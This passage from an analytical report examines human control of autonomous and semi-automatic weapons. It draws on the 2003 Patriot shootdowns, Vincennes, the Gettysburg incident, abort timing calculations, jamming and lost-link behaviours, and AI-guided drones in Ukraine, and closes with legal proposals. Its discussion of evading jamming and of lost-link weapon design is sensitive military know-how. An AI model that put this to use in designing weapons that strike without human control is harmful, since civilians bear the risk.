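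The 60% is also an average, and the rate may be much lower for the errors that matter most. An operator who sees only the weapon's infrared image will probably mistake a canvas-covered truck for a troop carrier, just as the weapon does. An operator helps most when using information that the weapon doesn't have, such as a second camera angle or a radio report from a scout.

### Better displays and better training

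Designers can start by making it easier for operators to follow what is going on. *FleetScape* reports that many interfaces for drone fleets spread information over separate video feeds, data panels and flat maps, so operators have to piece the scene together in their heads. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people monitored ground and air vehicles for hazards. Touch signals, alone or combined with visual ones, improved their awareness compared with visual signals alone and did not add to their workload. The study measured awareness with a rating technique, so it doesn't show that operators would stop more wrong strikes.

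Showing an operator more advice is riskier than showing more of the scene. Cummings and Guerlain describe a study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots given correct advice by a computer performed better than pilots given none, but those given wrong advice performed worse. That study's researchers recommended displays that present information without suggesting an action, unless the advice is perfectly reliable. For the Tomahawk, Cummings and Guerlain had the computer work out which missiles could reach a target and let the operator choose among them without a recommendation.

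Advice can also distract operators. In the experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, one group had software that predicted busy periods and suggested how to avoid them. Operators in this group became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. In the harder sessions, they lost significantly more time to unnoticed problems than the group with the timed veto.

Another remedy is to make operators think before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation first, or showing the advice only on request, and cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust in advice about healthy meals. This may not be enough, because participants in their own study had already committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Deliberating first probably helps only if the operator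 has something to deliberate about, such as a clear picture of the target.

Some designers hope that operators will trust AI more appropriately if the display explains how the AI reached its conclusion. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for UNIDIR, Puscas (2022) considers these efforts important but warns that they complicate the interaction, which can weaken human control. An operator with five seconds to decide has no time to read an explanation. Explanations would be more useful during training or when the crew reviews earlier strikes.

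Training cannot fully make up for a poor display. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among pilots, who are highly trained. It recommends keeping designs consistent, particularly in systems likely to be upgraded, and clearly explaining any departures to existing users. Otherwise an operator may react to an alert as the old software required. Puscas raises a related problem with weapons that keep learning, because an operator's understanding can become outdated without any announced upgrade.

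The content of the training matters as well. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told that an adviser had been extensively tested as when they were told it was still in testing. The description made almost no difference to comparable members of the public. Operators who know a weapon's test record, including the conditions in which it fails, have a better basis for trust than those who have only learned what AI is. The survey by Horowitz and Kahn suggests that a little general knowledge may even increase reliance, though it compared different people and did not train any of them.

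Machine errors should also be as rare in exercises as they are in real use. If every second target the machine proposes is wrong, operators learn to expect errors. To practise using a veto, they need to check a hundred proposed targets without knowing whether even one is a civilian truck.

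## Supervised air defence in combat

Machines have engaged targets under human supervision for longer in air defence than anywhere else. In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The crews had little practice at catching rare machine errors. Official inquiries into the accidents record what the operators saw, how long they had to act and what they did.

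### Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx

A Patriot battery's radar detects an object, and its computer classifies the object by its flight path and its response to identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The operators see the classification as a symbol on a screen. They must approve each engagement in semi-automatic mode but can only veto engagements in automatic mode (Hawley 2017, *Patriot Wars*). They can also abort a missile in flight. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. He mainly objects that automatic mode is close to all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement short of stopping it.

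Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles whose computer ran most of the battle once a person gave permission to start. That suited a system meant to fight at the edge of space in a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among aircraft, where misclassification is more likely, and when the Army introduced it in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews used it in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to handle each step. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war. The Army still trusted the automatic mode after the war, and it later reduced its crews' experience and training.

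Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, combines data from a ship's sensors, tracks many objects at once and displays them to the crew. It can fire automatically at tracks that meet conditions the crew has set, but in both Aegis accidents described below, the captain decided to shoot. With Phalanx, the close-in gun, the crew has less to do, and its main decision is when to switch on automatic mode. According to Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the British parliament, Phalanx can reportedly track six targets at once, and in automatic mode it engages incoming missiles without immediate human supervision.

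### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

A Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado's flight path as it began its descent matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them, and they had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no answer, and fired.

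IFF failed on both the Tornado and the battery. The Tornado's encrypted transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could have queried a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but it had not loaded the codes. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The British inquiry describes the battery as operating "autonomously" because of this isolation, not because of its software.

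US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the failed transponder. It found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry also listed the broad criteria, the rules of engagement, the planning of air routes and the crew's training as contributing factors. The Army had taught crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. If this crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified the jet.

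Hawley links the accident to the automatic mode, while the British summary describes the crew deciding to launch. Even if the crew did approve the launch, their approval would have been a weak safeguard, because they learned of both the symbol and the missing IFF reply through the battery's own equipment and had no wider picture of the airspace to check them against.

### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

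After the Tornado was shot down, Patriot commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, they kept batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. This added a kind of approval step, but making a launcher ready would also release any engagement already pending.

On 2 April a battery in central Iraq mistook a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier for an incoming missile and reported it. According to Central Command's account in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the command centre also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, detected it and concluded that a missile was heading for the battery's own position. The reports reinforced one another, and the centre ordered two launches.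 The aircraft's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

In Hawley's account, radar interference had produced a false track, and the computer never misidentified the aircraft. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, said "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, which the director either did not know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor then switched on its seeker, detected no missile where one should have been, and homed in on the F/A-18.

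These accounts conflict over what the radar had detected and whether anyone meant to fire. Central Command's summary did not explain the misidentification, so it doesn't rule out interference. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, but it gives no details either. Hawley, who worked on the Army's own study of the accidents, explains more, but he published his account almost fourteen years later. Whichever version is right, the second battery's report was much weaker evidence than the crews believed, because two Patriot radars running similar software may share a flaw.

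An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command's spokeswoman said in 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

Some sources date these losses a day later because it was already past midnight in the region. The Tornado went down at 23:48 GMT on 22 March, which was 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974, Thursday 3 April 2003* puts the F/A-18 loss at 00:45 local time. This matches the time in Garamone's *Coalition land forces approaching Baghdad*, about 3:45 p.m. US Eastern time on 2 April. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, confirms the total of three dead.

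### What changed afterwards

After the second accident, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, barred crews from firing without specific permission for each shot, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get that permission. Hawley says the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the war, and that luckily no more missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

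The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. Encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation, designed for heavy missile attacks, did not suit a war with few enemy missiles and tens of thousands of friendly flights. The Board called for more operator oversight and control, and for safe corridors for returning aircraft. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that some of the skills needed to follow the wider air picture had atrophied because training had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years.

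By December 2004 the U.S. Army had added satellite radios at battalion command posts and improved the classification software, according to its *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). The RAF's reviewing commander recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

Hawley credits the Army with accepting that Patriot can be wrong and teaching crews to question its classifications. But the Army did not lengthen training substantially, and operators still changed jobs before they became truly proficient. Errors like those of 2003 kept appearing in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the test script. He concludes that a poorly trained crew turns a supervised weapon into "a de facto fully automated system". He had warned of these problems in an unpublished paper in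 1992, eleven years before the shootdowns.

### Vincennes: people who misread good data

The Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* gives the death toll as 290. People had classified the aircraft and the captain gave the order to fire, so the greater human control that is an obvious remedy for what happened in 2003 did not prevent this shootdown.

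Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from a joint civilian and military airfield. In a review included in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that a sailor picked up an IFF code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The sailor had set the IFF equipment to query the area around the airfield, and it did not automatically follow the airliner, so the code may have come from another aircraft. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the F-14 label.

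The captain had less than five minutes to decide after learning of the possible threat. In the 20 to 30 seconds before his decision, a crew member reported that the aircraft was descending, as it might in an attack. Three others believed the same, though perhaps not independently. The airliner was in fact climbing, and the ship's sensor data were accurate.

With an extra approval step, the same captain would still have received the same wrong report. Better displays might have helped more. Crowe recommended showing on the ship's large screen whether a contact was ascending or descending, and separating crucial information from the rest. The IFF setting was also partly a design problem. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces both the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns to flaws in how armed forces acquire systems and develop software, a useful corrective to blaming either the crews or automation itself.

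Crowe doubted that the altitude error decided the outcome, because the aircraft was approaching, had not answered repeated warnings and could have attacked from its true height. If he was right, even a perfect display might not have saved the aircraft in the time available. His judgement deserves somewhat less weight because he was reviewing the conduct of American forces and assigned the main responsibility to Iran.

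A later Aegis accident shows that newer equipment did not remove the difficulty. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy jets returning to their carrier in the Red Sea, mistaking them for Houthi missiles. It shot down the first jet, whose crew ejected and survived. The missile fired at the second passed one or two plane lengths behind it. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. Its IFF and its data link with other forces had failed repeatedly, yet the sailors on watch did not know that IFF was down. The investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent".

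*Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after a radio call of "Stop shooting at us." The crew had the means to intervene, but they did not have an accurate idea of which instruments to trust, and nobody was able to correct the captain's understanding of the situation in time.

### Whether the human role has become nominal

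In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts catalogued 28 air-defence systems and looked closely at four involved in the downing of civilian or friendly aircraft. They argue that human control has become meaningless because these systems are too fast and complex for operators to deliberate, and because decades of handing tasks to machines have steadily reduced operators to "minimal but impossibly complex roles". They contend that armed forces have come to treat this as normal without ever openly deciding to, and that this acceptance undermines the effort in Geneva to make meaningful human control a legal requirement.

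They would require operators to understand how the system selects targets and where it fails, to know enough about the situation, and to be able to scrutinise the machine's output, as well as to abort an attack. The operators who fired on the Tornado fell short on the first three, because they had little training in false alarms, a poor view of the airspace and instructions to trust the computer.

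Defenders of these weapons can point to decades of use and to their performance against real missile attacks. In 2003 Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Even Hawley thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against many ballistic missiles at once, when an operator who distrusts the system and interferes too much becomes a danger. Watts also acknowledged in evidence to parliament that British forces have used air defences within set control parameters for decades.

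This reply is persuasive for a ship or base under missile attack, but much weaker when many aircraft are in the area. Bode and Watts also have a point about precedent, since Singapore cited air defence when it argued in Geneva against constant human control. But Singapore made that argument openly, so it is hardly evidence of an unspoken norm.

### Accidents without a denominator

Patriot's friendly-fire rate in 2003 was high per engagement but low per sortie. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at two of 11 engagements, or 18%, and called the rate unacceptable. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot crews shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. Because there were roughly 4,600 friendly sorties for every enemy missile engaged, even a very rare misclassification can account for a large share of engagements.

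Neither figure is a reliable estimate of future risk. If the 11 engagements were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share that hit friendly aircraft would run from about 2% to 52%. The number of sorties is a poor denominator because many aircraft may never have come near a Patriot battery.

Accident investigations show how supervision can fail. A crew can trust a broken IFF system, two batteries can reinforce each other's error, and an order to prepare can lead to a launch. The investigations don't show how often these failures happen, or whether a manual system would have done better in the same war. That would require counts of correct engagements, wrong shots that operators stopped, and sound shots that they blocked, but an operator's decision to spare an aircraft rarely prompts an inquiry. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that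 Patriot crews let six Iraqi missiles pass because of where they were expected to land, but that count covers missiles, not aircraft mistaken for them.

The argument from decades of safe use has the same gap. A gun that spends twenty years switched off, or in automatic mode on an empty ocean, provides little evidence about how its crew would respond to an unexpected airliner. The length of service matters less than how often operators had to distinguish a threat from something harmless.

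Even a simple count of accidents can change as new reports come out. When three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait during the US campaign against Iran, Central Command first attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. According to Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait*, later press reports suggested that a single Kuwaiti fighter had shot down all three.

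## Taking back control after release

The Patriot and Aegis crews in these accidents were at their consoles when their weapons fired. An operator who relies on the ability to take back control doesn't have to be watching, and so starts with less knowledge than those crews when stepping in. But the operator can do other work while the weapon searches, and can still respond to a change that nobody foresaw before release.

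Stepping in takes six steps:

1. Something alerts a human to a problem.
2. The human works out where the weapon is, what it will do next and who is nearby.
3. The human decides whether to intervene, and how.
4. The human sends an order.
5. The order reaches the weapon over a working link.
6. The weapon obeys before the strike becomes unavoidable.

If any step fails or takes too long, the strike goes ahead.

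The weapon is often a poor source for the alert. Designers can program it to report a fault or a boundary, but if it mistakes a truck full of families for a troop carrier, its software registers a normal match. The alert then has to come from a scout, another drone or a neighbouring unit, which must know whom to contact and have a way to do it. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado could reach its headquarters only through another battery's radio.

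Operators rely largely on the display to work out what is happening because, as Puscas points out, people who operate a weapon from a distance perceive it only through its interface. The 2023 edition of the US directive requires interfaces to be "readily understandable to trained operators" (annotated copy by the Washington think tank CNAS, 2023). Someone returning from another task probably needs to see first how much time is left and what has changed since they last looked.

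### Four orders and who may give them

| Order | What the weapon does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect | Flies to a different target or area | The new target may be unlawful too |
| Abort | Breaks off one strike but stays active | It may attack the same object again a minute later |
| Disable | Stops searching and can no longer strike | It may crash, or leave live explosives on the ground |
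| Self-destruct | Destroys itself, usually by exploding | Debris may injure people below |

After a human aborts a strike on a truck, the truck still matches the target profile and the weapon could still attack it. The human therefore also has to move the search area, exclude the truck or disable the weapon. The ICRC makes a similar distinction between intervening in a specific function of a machine and intervening in its broader goals.

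Redirecting a weapon amounts to ordering a new attack. Whoever does it should have the authority to launch one, and enough information to verify the new target and weigh the likely civilian harm. Mistakenly stopping a weapon usually does less harm than mistakenly redirecting it, at least when the weapon is being used to attack tanks rather than to defend a ship, so it makes sense to let more people order a stop. Asking a superior also takes time, and a weapon flying at 50 metres a second travels another 500 metres in 10 seconds.

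Aboard the Gettysburg, almost five minutes passed between the radio call to stop shooting and the watch officer's order to cease fire. If several people can stop a weapon, one person's confusion matters less. But they will also stop it by mistake more often, and an enemy will have more passwords to steal. A reasonable compromise would let the commander, the operator on duty and a designated observer near the target abort a strike, but let only the commander redirect it. Someone who knows what is underneath the weapon should decide whether it self-destructs.

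### An illustrative last abort point

The times in this example are hypothetical. They assume that the human is busy with something else when the alert arrives.

| Step | Time | Distance at 50 m/s | Distance at 200 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 10 s | 500 m | 2 km |
| Understand the situation | 20 s | 1 km | 4 km |
| Decide | 10 s | 500 m | 2 km |
| Order travels over the link | 2 s | 100 m | 400 m |
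| Weapon turns away | 8 s | 400 m | 1.6 km |
| **Total** | **50 s** | **2.5 km** | **10 km** |

The alert must therefore come while the slower weapon is at least 2.5 km from its target, or the faster one at least 10 km. The last chance to abort comes 10 seconds before impact, because the order and the turn take that long. The slower weapon is then 500 metres from its target.

The human's part takes 40 of the 50 seconds. A link with no delay would save two seconds, while a display that halved the time the human needs to understand the situation would save ten.

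An alert that the weapon sends on detecting a target may come too late. If a munition flying at 50 metres a second detects a tank from 1 km away and dives at once, it hits after 20 seconds, but the human needed 50 seconds. The designers could make it circle for at least 30 seconds before diving. Otherwise the human needs an earlier warning from another source.

Civilians also move during those 50 seconds. A truck travelling at 15 metres a second, or 54 km/h, covers 750 metres, so an observer has to raise the alarm about trucks that are still well outside the blast radius. If a truck enters it during the last 10 seconds, even an attentive operator can't call off the strike.

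A human who has enough time to stop a strike may still fail to stop it. Suppose the human notices 70% of problems and the link works 90% of the time. If these are independent, the chance that both go right is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%. The human may also make the wrong decision or make it too late, so at most 63 of every 100 strikes that should be stopped will be. If the human decides correctly and in time in 80% of the cases where both go right, that number falls to about 50.

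A perfect link would raise the 63% only to 70%, while it would rise to 81% if operators noticed 90% of problems. The two failures may also have a common cause, since heavy fighting causes both jamming and distraction. They would then coincide more often, which could raise the average to as much as 70%, but operators would be least able to take back control in the heaviest fighting.

### Returning to a task after inattention

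Researchers have studied this problem most closely in civilian vehicles. In a typical driver takeover study, a simulated car drives itself while a volunteer reads or does another task. An alarm sounds, and the researchers measure how long the volunteer takes to steer or brake and how well they drive afterwards. People can grab a steering wheel before they know what is in front of them, so a quick reaction doesn't prove that the driver has understood the road.

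The ICRC uses cars and aircraft to explain why a human cannot always take over safely. The driver of a self-driving car may have no time to brake before a collision. Switching from autopilot to manual control can be catastrophic if the pilot doesn't know the aircraft's situation. The ICRC cites an article on the crash of Air France Flight 447 on this point. Interrupting a machine can also be more dangerous than waiting, because an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air and an emergency stop on a busy motorway can cause an accident.

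Reaction times from driving studies are a poor guide to how quickly weapon operators can react. A driver is at the scene and controls the car directly. A weapon operator may have to work out which of several munitions has a problem, using a narrow camera view and a delayed signal. Driving studies also use an alarm to alert the driver. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment with simulated armed drones, most of the waiting occurred because participants hadn't noticed a problem, even though supervising the drones was their only job.

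Aborting a strike is in one respect easier than taking over the driving of a car, because the operator only has to send an order, while the driver has to drive competently at once. This suggests that operators could safely abort a strike while knowing less about the situation than they would need to know to redirect the weapon. Armed forces would have to measure how long their own crews need for each.

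### Why a link is also a liability

An enemy can jam a link, break into it or use it to find the weapon. Jamming is the most familiar of these problems in Ukraine. Devices that drown out a pilot's signal once protected only the most valuable equipment there, but are now common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles. An early Euromaidan Press report on Ukraine's AI guidance cites a Ukrainian official who told Reuters that most units flying first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by onboard camera, were hitting only 30–50% of their targets.

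The first US directive on autonomous weapons, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, listed jamming, spoofing and cyber attacks among the failures that could lead to unintended engagements. How much harm an intruder can do depends on which orders the weapon accepts. A false order to stop does little more than jamming would, but an intruder who can redirect the weapon can choose its next target. This is a good reason to protect redirection more heavily than the stop order, or to leave it out of weapons that don't need it.

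A weapon that transmits video can also give away its position or let the enemy watch the video. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes an attack by a Ukrainian drone, based on a video feed that Russian forces had intercepted.

But a weapon can receive orders without transmitting. Designers could give it a receiver that accepts only a coded order to stop, while scouts watch the area by other means. Because the weapon would stay silent, the sender would not know whether the order had arrived. A jammer near the target could also still block it.

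A drone controlled through an optical fibre needs no radio link that an enemy could detect or jam. The Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov, cited in Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026), warned that Russia was already testing a fibre-optic version of its Molniya attack drone. Fibres can break, and they limit a drone's range to the length of the spool. At shorter ranges, though, an army may be able to avoid jamming without giving up control.

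### What the weapon does when contact fails

A weapon can detect that it has lost contact with its control station if the station sends a short coded signal at regular intervals. After missing a set number of signals, the weapon switches to a preprogrammed behaviour.

| Behaviour | Suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue to a target that a human has chosen | The last part of a short attack | Nobody can stop the strike if civilians arrive |
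| Continue searching for targets | Areas that stay free of civilians | The weapon selects new targets that nobody can veto |
| Return, or circle until contact resumes | Weapons with spare fuel and independent navigation | The enemy may follow the weapon home |
| Become harmless | Areas where nobody is underneath | The enemy may recover the weapon, or civilians may find its explosives |

People often describe the first two behaviours as carrying on without a link, but they leave very different decisions to the machine. An earlier edition of the US Department of Defense directive distinguished between them by requiring that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles be designed not to select new targets by themselves if communications failed. That rule covered weapons meant to attack only targets a person had selected, so it did not forbid an autonomous weapon from searching without a link.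 The directive may have changed since the 2023 edition. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days.

If a weapon returns or becomes harmless when jammed, the enemy can defend a target with a strong enough jammer. Commanders who lose many weapons this way will want to switch the safeguard off. Over a valley where civilians may appear, losing those attacks is usually justified, since a weapon that keeps searching may hit someone its operators would have spared. The UN draft of December 2025 would have accepted automatic deactivation as an alternative to timely deactivation by a human, and the automatic version may be the only one that works if jamming is likely.

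Designers also have to choose how long the weapon waits after losing radio contact before it reacts. Contact can drop for a few seconds behind a hill, and a weapon that aborted its attack at every interruption would be nearly useless. With a 30-second wait, a weapon flying at 50 metres a second covers 1.5 km before it reacts. If it is closer to the target than that when contact fails, it continues its attack and the safeguard never takes effect.

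A fail-safe can have triggers other than lost contact. The ICRC suggests that it could also deactivate a weapon that malfunctions or enters unfamiliar surroundings, though the weapon must then be able to detect that its surroundings are unfamiliar.

### Drones that finish an attack alone in Ukraine

Many drones in Ukraine continue to a chosen target when they lose contact with the pilot. The pilot marks the target on the video image, the drone locks on, and software steers it there. Pavlov and Hunder (2025) report in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* that Ukraine had introduced dozens of such systems, some of them in thousands of drones. A pilot with the call sign Mex told them he had hit an apparent Russian tank 20 kilometres away and could not have done so without this guidance.

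Ukraine maintains that a human must make any decision to strike. The Kyiv Independent compares the lock-on software to focus tracking in an ordinary digital camera. Russia has developed similar drones, including the Tyuvik. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, the Tyuvik's developers announced serial production in May 2025 and said that once an operator had chosen a target, the drone could strike it without satellite navigation or contact with the pilot.

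A person still chooses the target, so these drones would probably fall outside the UN group's definition of an autonomous weapon. But they remove the last chance to abort. Mex said he could set an aim point two or three kilometres from a car and the software would adjust to the car by itself. At 50 metres a second, that distance takes 40 to 60 seconds to fly. The sequence above takes 50 seconds, so a pilot who had turned to other work would barely have time to abort even with a perfect link. A pilot who was watching could skip the first two steps and abort in 20 seconds, so losing the link matters much more when the pilot is watching.

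Mex's description also makes it hard to separate choosing a target from homing in on it. His account suggests that the software had learned to recognise cars and motorcycles and moved the aim point to the nearest match. If two cars are close together, the pilot may choose one and the software the other. People in the industry told Pavlov and Hunder that the software often still needed improvement.

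The technology has since spread to drones that fly farther. According to the website Trench Art, short-range quadcopters began to get AI targeting on a large scale in 2025, and fixed-wing drones followed in 2026. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, describes drones with a range of 30–200 km, such as the American-developed Hornet, that home in on targets semi-autonomously. Analysts counted 130 strikes by drones in this range class on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. At 50 metres a second, a 200 km flight takes over an hour, so the situation on the road has far more time to change than it does during a final approach.

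Accounts differ on who chooses the Hornet's targets. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* that the drone can select a truck or armoured vehicle without a connection to its pilot, but that AI's precise role is unclear. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Deploys Ex-Google CEO-Backed AI Hornet Drones Against Russian Logistics*, citing the German newspaper BILD, reports that an operator approves targets over a Starlink satellite link before the strike. Both accounts could be true if the operator approves targets while the link works and the drone proceeds without approval when it fails. The operator's role would then depend on Russian jamming as much as on Ukrainian policy.

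In a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, the drones apparently had no link to an operator at all. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that one of about six Molniya drones killed three civilians at a petrol station. Ukrainian investigators found cameras and small Nvidia computers in the wreckage of such drones, but no antennas for contact with an operator. They believe an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where it picks out an object it has been trained to recognise, such as a propane tank. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) adds that experts believe these were the first people Russia had killed without a human in the loop.

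This account rests on Ukrainian officials and experts, and the Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The missing antennas are still strong evidence that the disconnection was deliberate, which is a narrower claim than full autonomy. If the operator had chosen that petrol station, one could argue that a person had selected the specific target and that the drone fell outside the UN definition, but even then nobody could have called it back.

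Some of the drones in the attack failed to explode, and Ukrainian experts could read the terrain images on an unencrypted computer and examine the code. This gives armies a reason to prefer self-destruction to a harmless landing, even where landing would be safer for people below. Encrypting the computer would weaken that reason, but the enemy would still recover the hardware.

Ukraine is also testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. Meduza noted in August that no deaths from those tests had been reported.

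### Built-in "reentry" pathways

Some lawyers expect states to use autonomous weapons whatever the outcome of the talks in Geneva, and want designers to build in a way for humans to take back control. The law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and the law student Carolyn Sharp propose "reentry" command pathways for this purpose in *Reentering the Loop*, from the Lieber Institute, a centre at West Point that studies the law of war. They assume that states will already have confirmed that the weapons can comply with the law. A human would step in only in rare situations that the software's data had not prepared it for.

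Jensen and Sharp identify three problems that states would have to solve. People will hesitate to overrule a machine that is usually right, so armed forces must encourage them to do so when necessary. Commanders must keep enough control to remain responsible for what the weapon does. And states need a way to penalise people who step in wrongly and make matters worse.

Their main example is a Soviet officer whose computer showed incoming nuclear missiles and rated the data as highly reliable, but who declined to report an attack. The missiles did not exist. The case is good evidence that a person can catch an error by using knowledge the computer lacks, but the officer did not have to take back control. Others were waiting for his report, and without it no retaliation followed. Once an autonomous weapon has been released, the strike goes ahead unless someone intervenes. His decision is therefore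 a better argument for requiring human approval than for a reentry pathway.

The proposed penalties could also discourage the interventions that Jensen and Sharp want. Jensen and Sharp would excuse a justified override even if it turned out badly, but propose no matching penalty for someone who sees a problem and does nothing. An operator who isn't sure about a truck would risk less punishment by not intervening. States could correct this by judging both intervention and inaction on what the person could reasonably have known at the time. The legal duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack already gives them a basis for doing so.

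Jensen and Sharp also contend that commanders who cannot turn a weapon off "cannot be held responsible for an errant system". This goes too far as a general rule. A commander who releases a munition without a link over a valley with a road has chosen the weapon and the place, and should answer for that choice. Otherwise an army could reduce its commanders' responsibility by removing the link from its weapons.

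A pathway works only if someone notices the problem and the link survives jamming, and the proposal doesn't address either requirement. The pathway would still be worth building into many weapons, because stopping even half of the strikes that turn out to be unlawful would save lives. But a commander who would consider a mission too dangerous without the pathway should not approve it on the assumption that someone will step in, because in the example above at least 37 of every 100 necessary aborts fail.

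## When the absence of a human rules out use

A commander who can't count on anyone stepping in has to decide whether a mission is acceptable with nobody able to control the weapon. IHL doesn't prohibit disconnection in itself, and a rule that did would outlaw ordinary artillery. But disconnection leaves nobody to correct what the commander failed to foresee. It therefore rules out a mission if the weapon's effects are unpredictable, if its software can change in unforeseen ways, or if its targets may gain legal protection before the strike. Some critics argue that killing without a human at the last step is wrong even if the weapon is predictable.

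### Effects that nobody can foresee and limit

IHL prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct them at a specific military objective or limit their effects as the law requires. It also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, even with lawful weapons. According to the ICRC, the rule on weapons requires an autonomous weapon to be capable of lawful use in all normal or expected circumstances, while the rule on attacks concerns one particular situation.

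Suppose a munition recognises tanks reliably in open desert but confuses them with bulldozers in a city. An army that expects to use it only in deserts may acquire it. An officer who then releases it in a city full of building sites carries out an indiscriminate attack. If the army expects to fight in cities too, it has to improve the munition or formally restrict it to deserts.

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban the use of autonomous weapons whose effects cannot be "sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". Users would have to know how the sensors work, what the target profile contains, how the weapon can fail and how an enemy might deceive it. The ICRC compares this to precision-guided bombs. An officer who uses a laser-guided bomb needs to know that smoke can defeat the laser, but doesn't need to know how to build the bomb.

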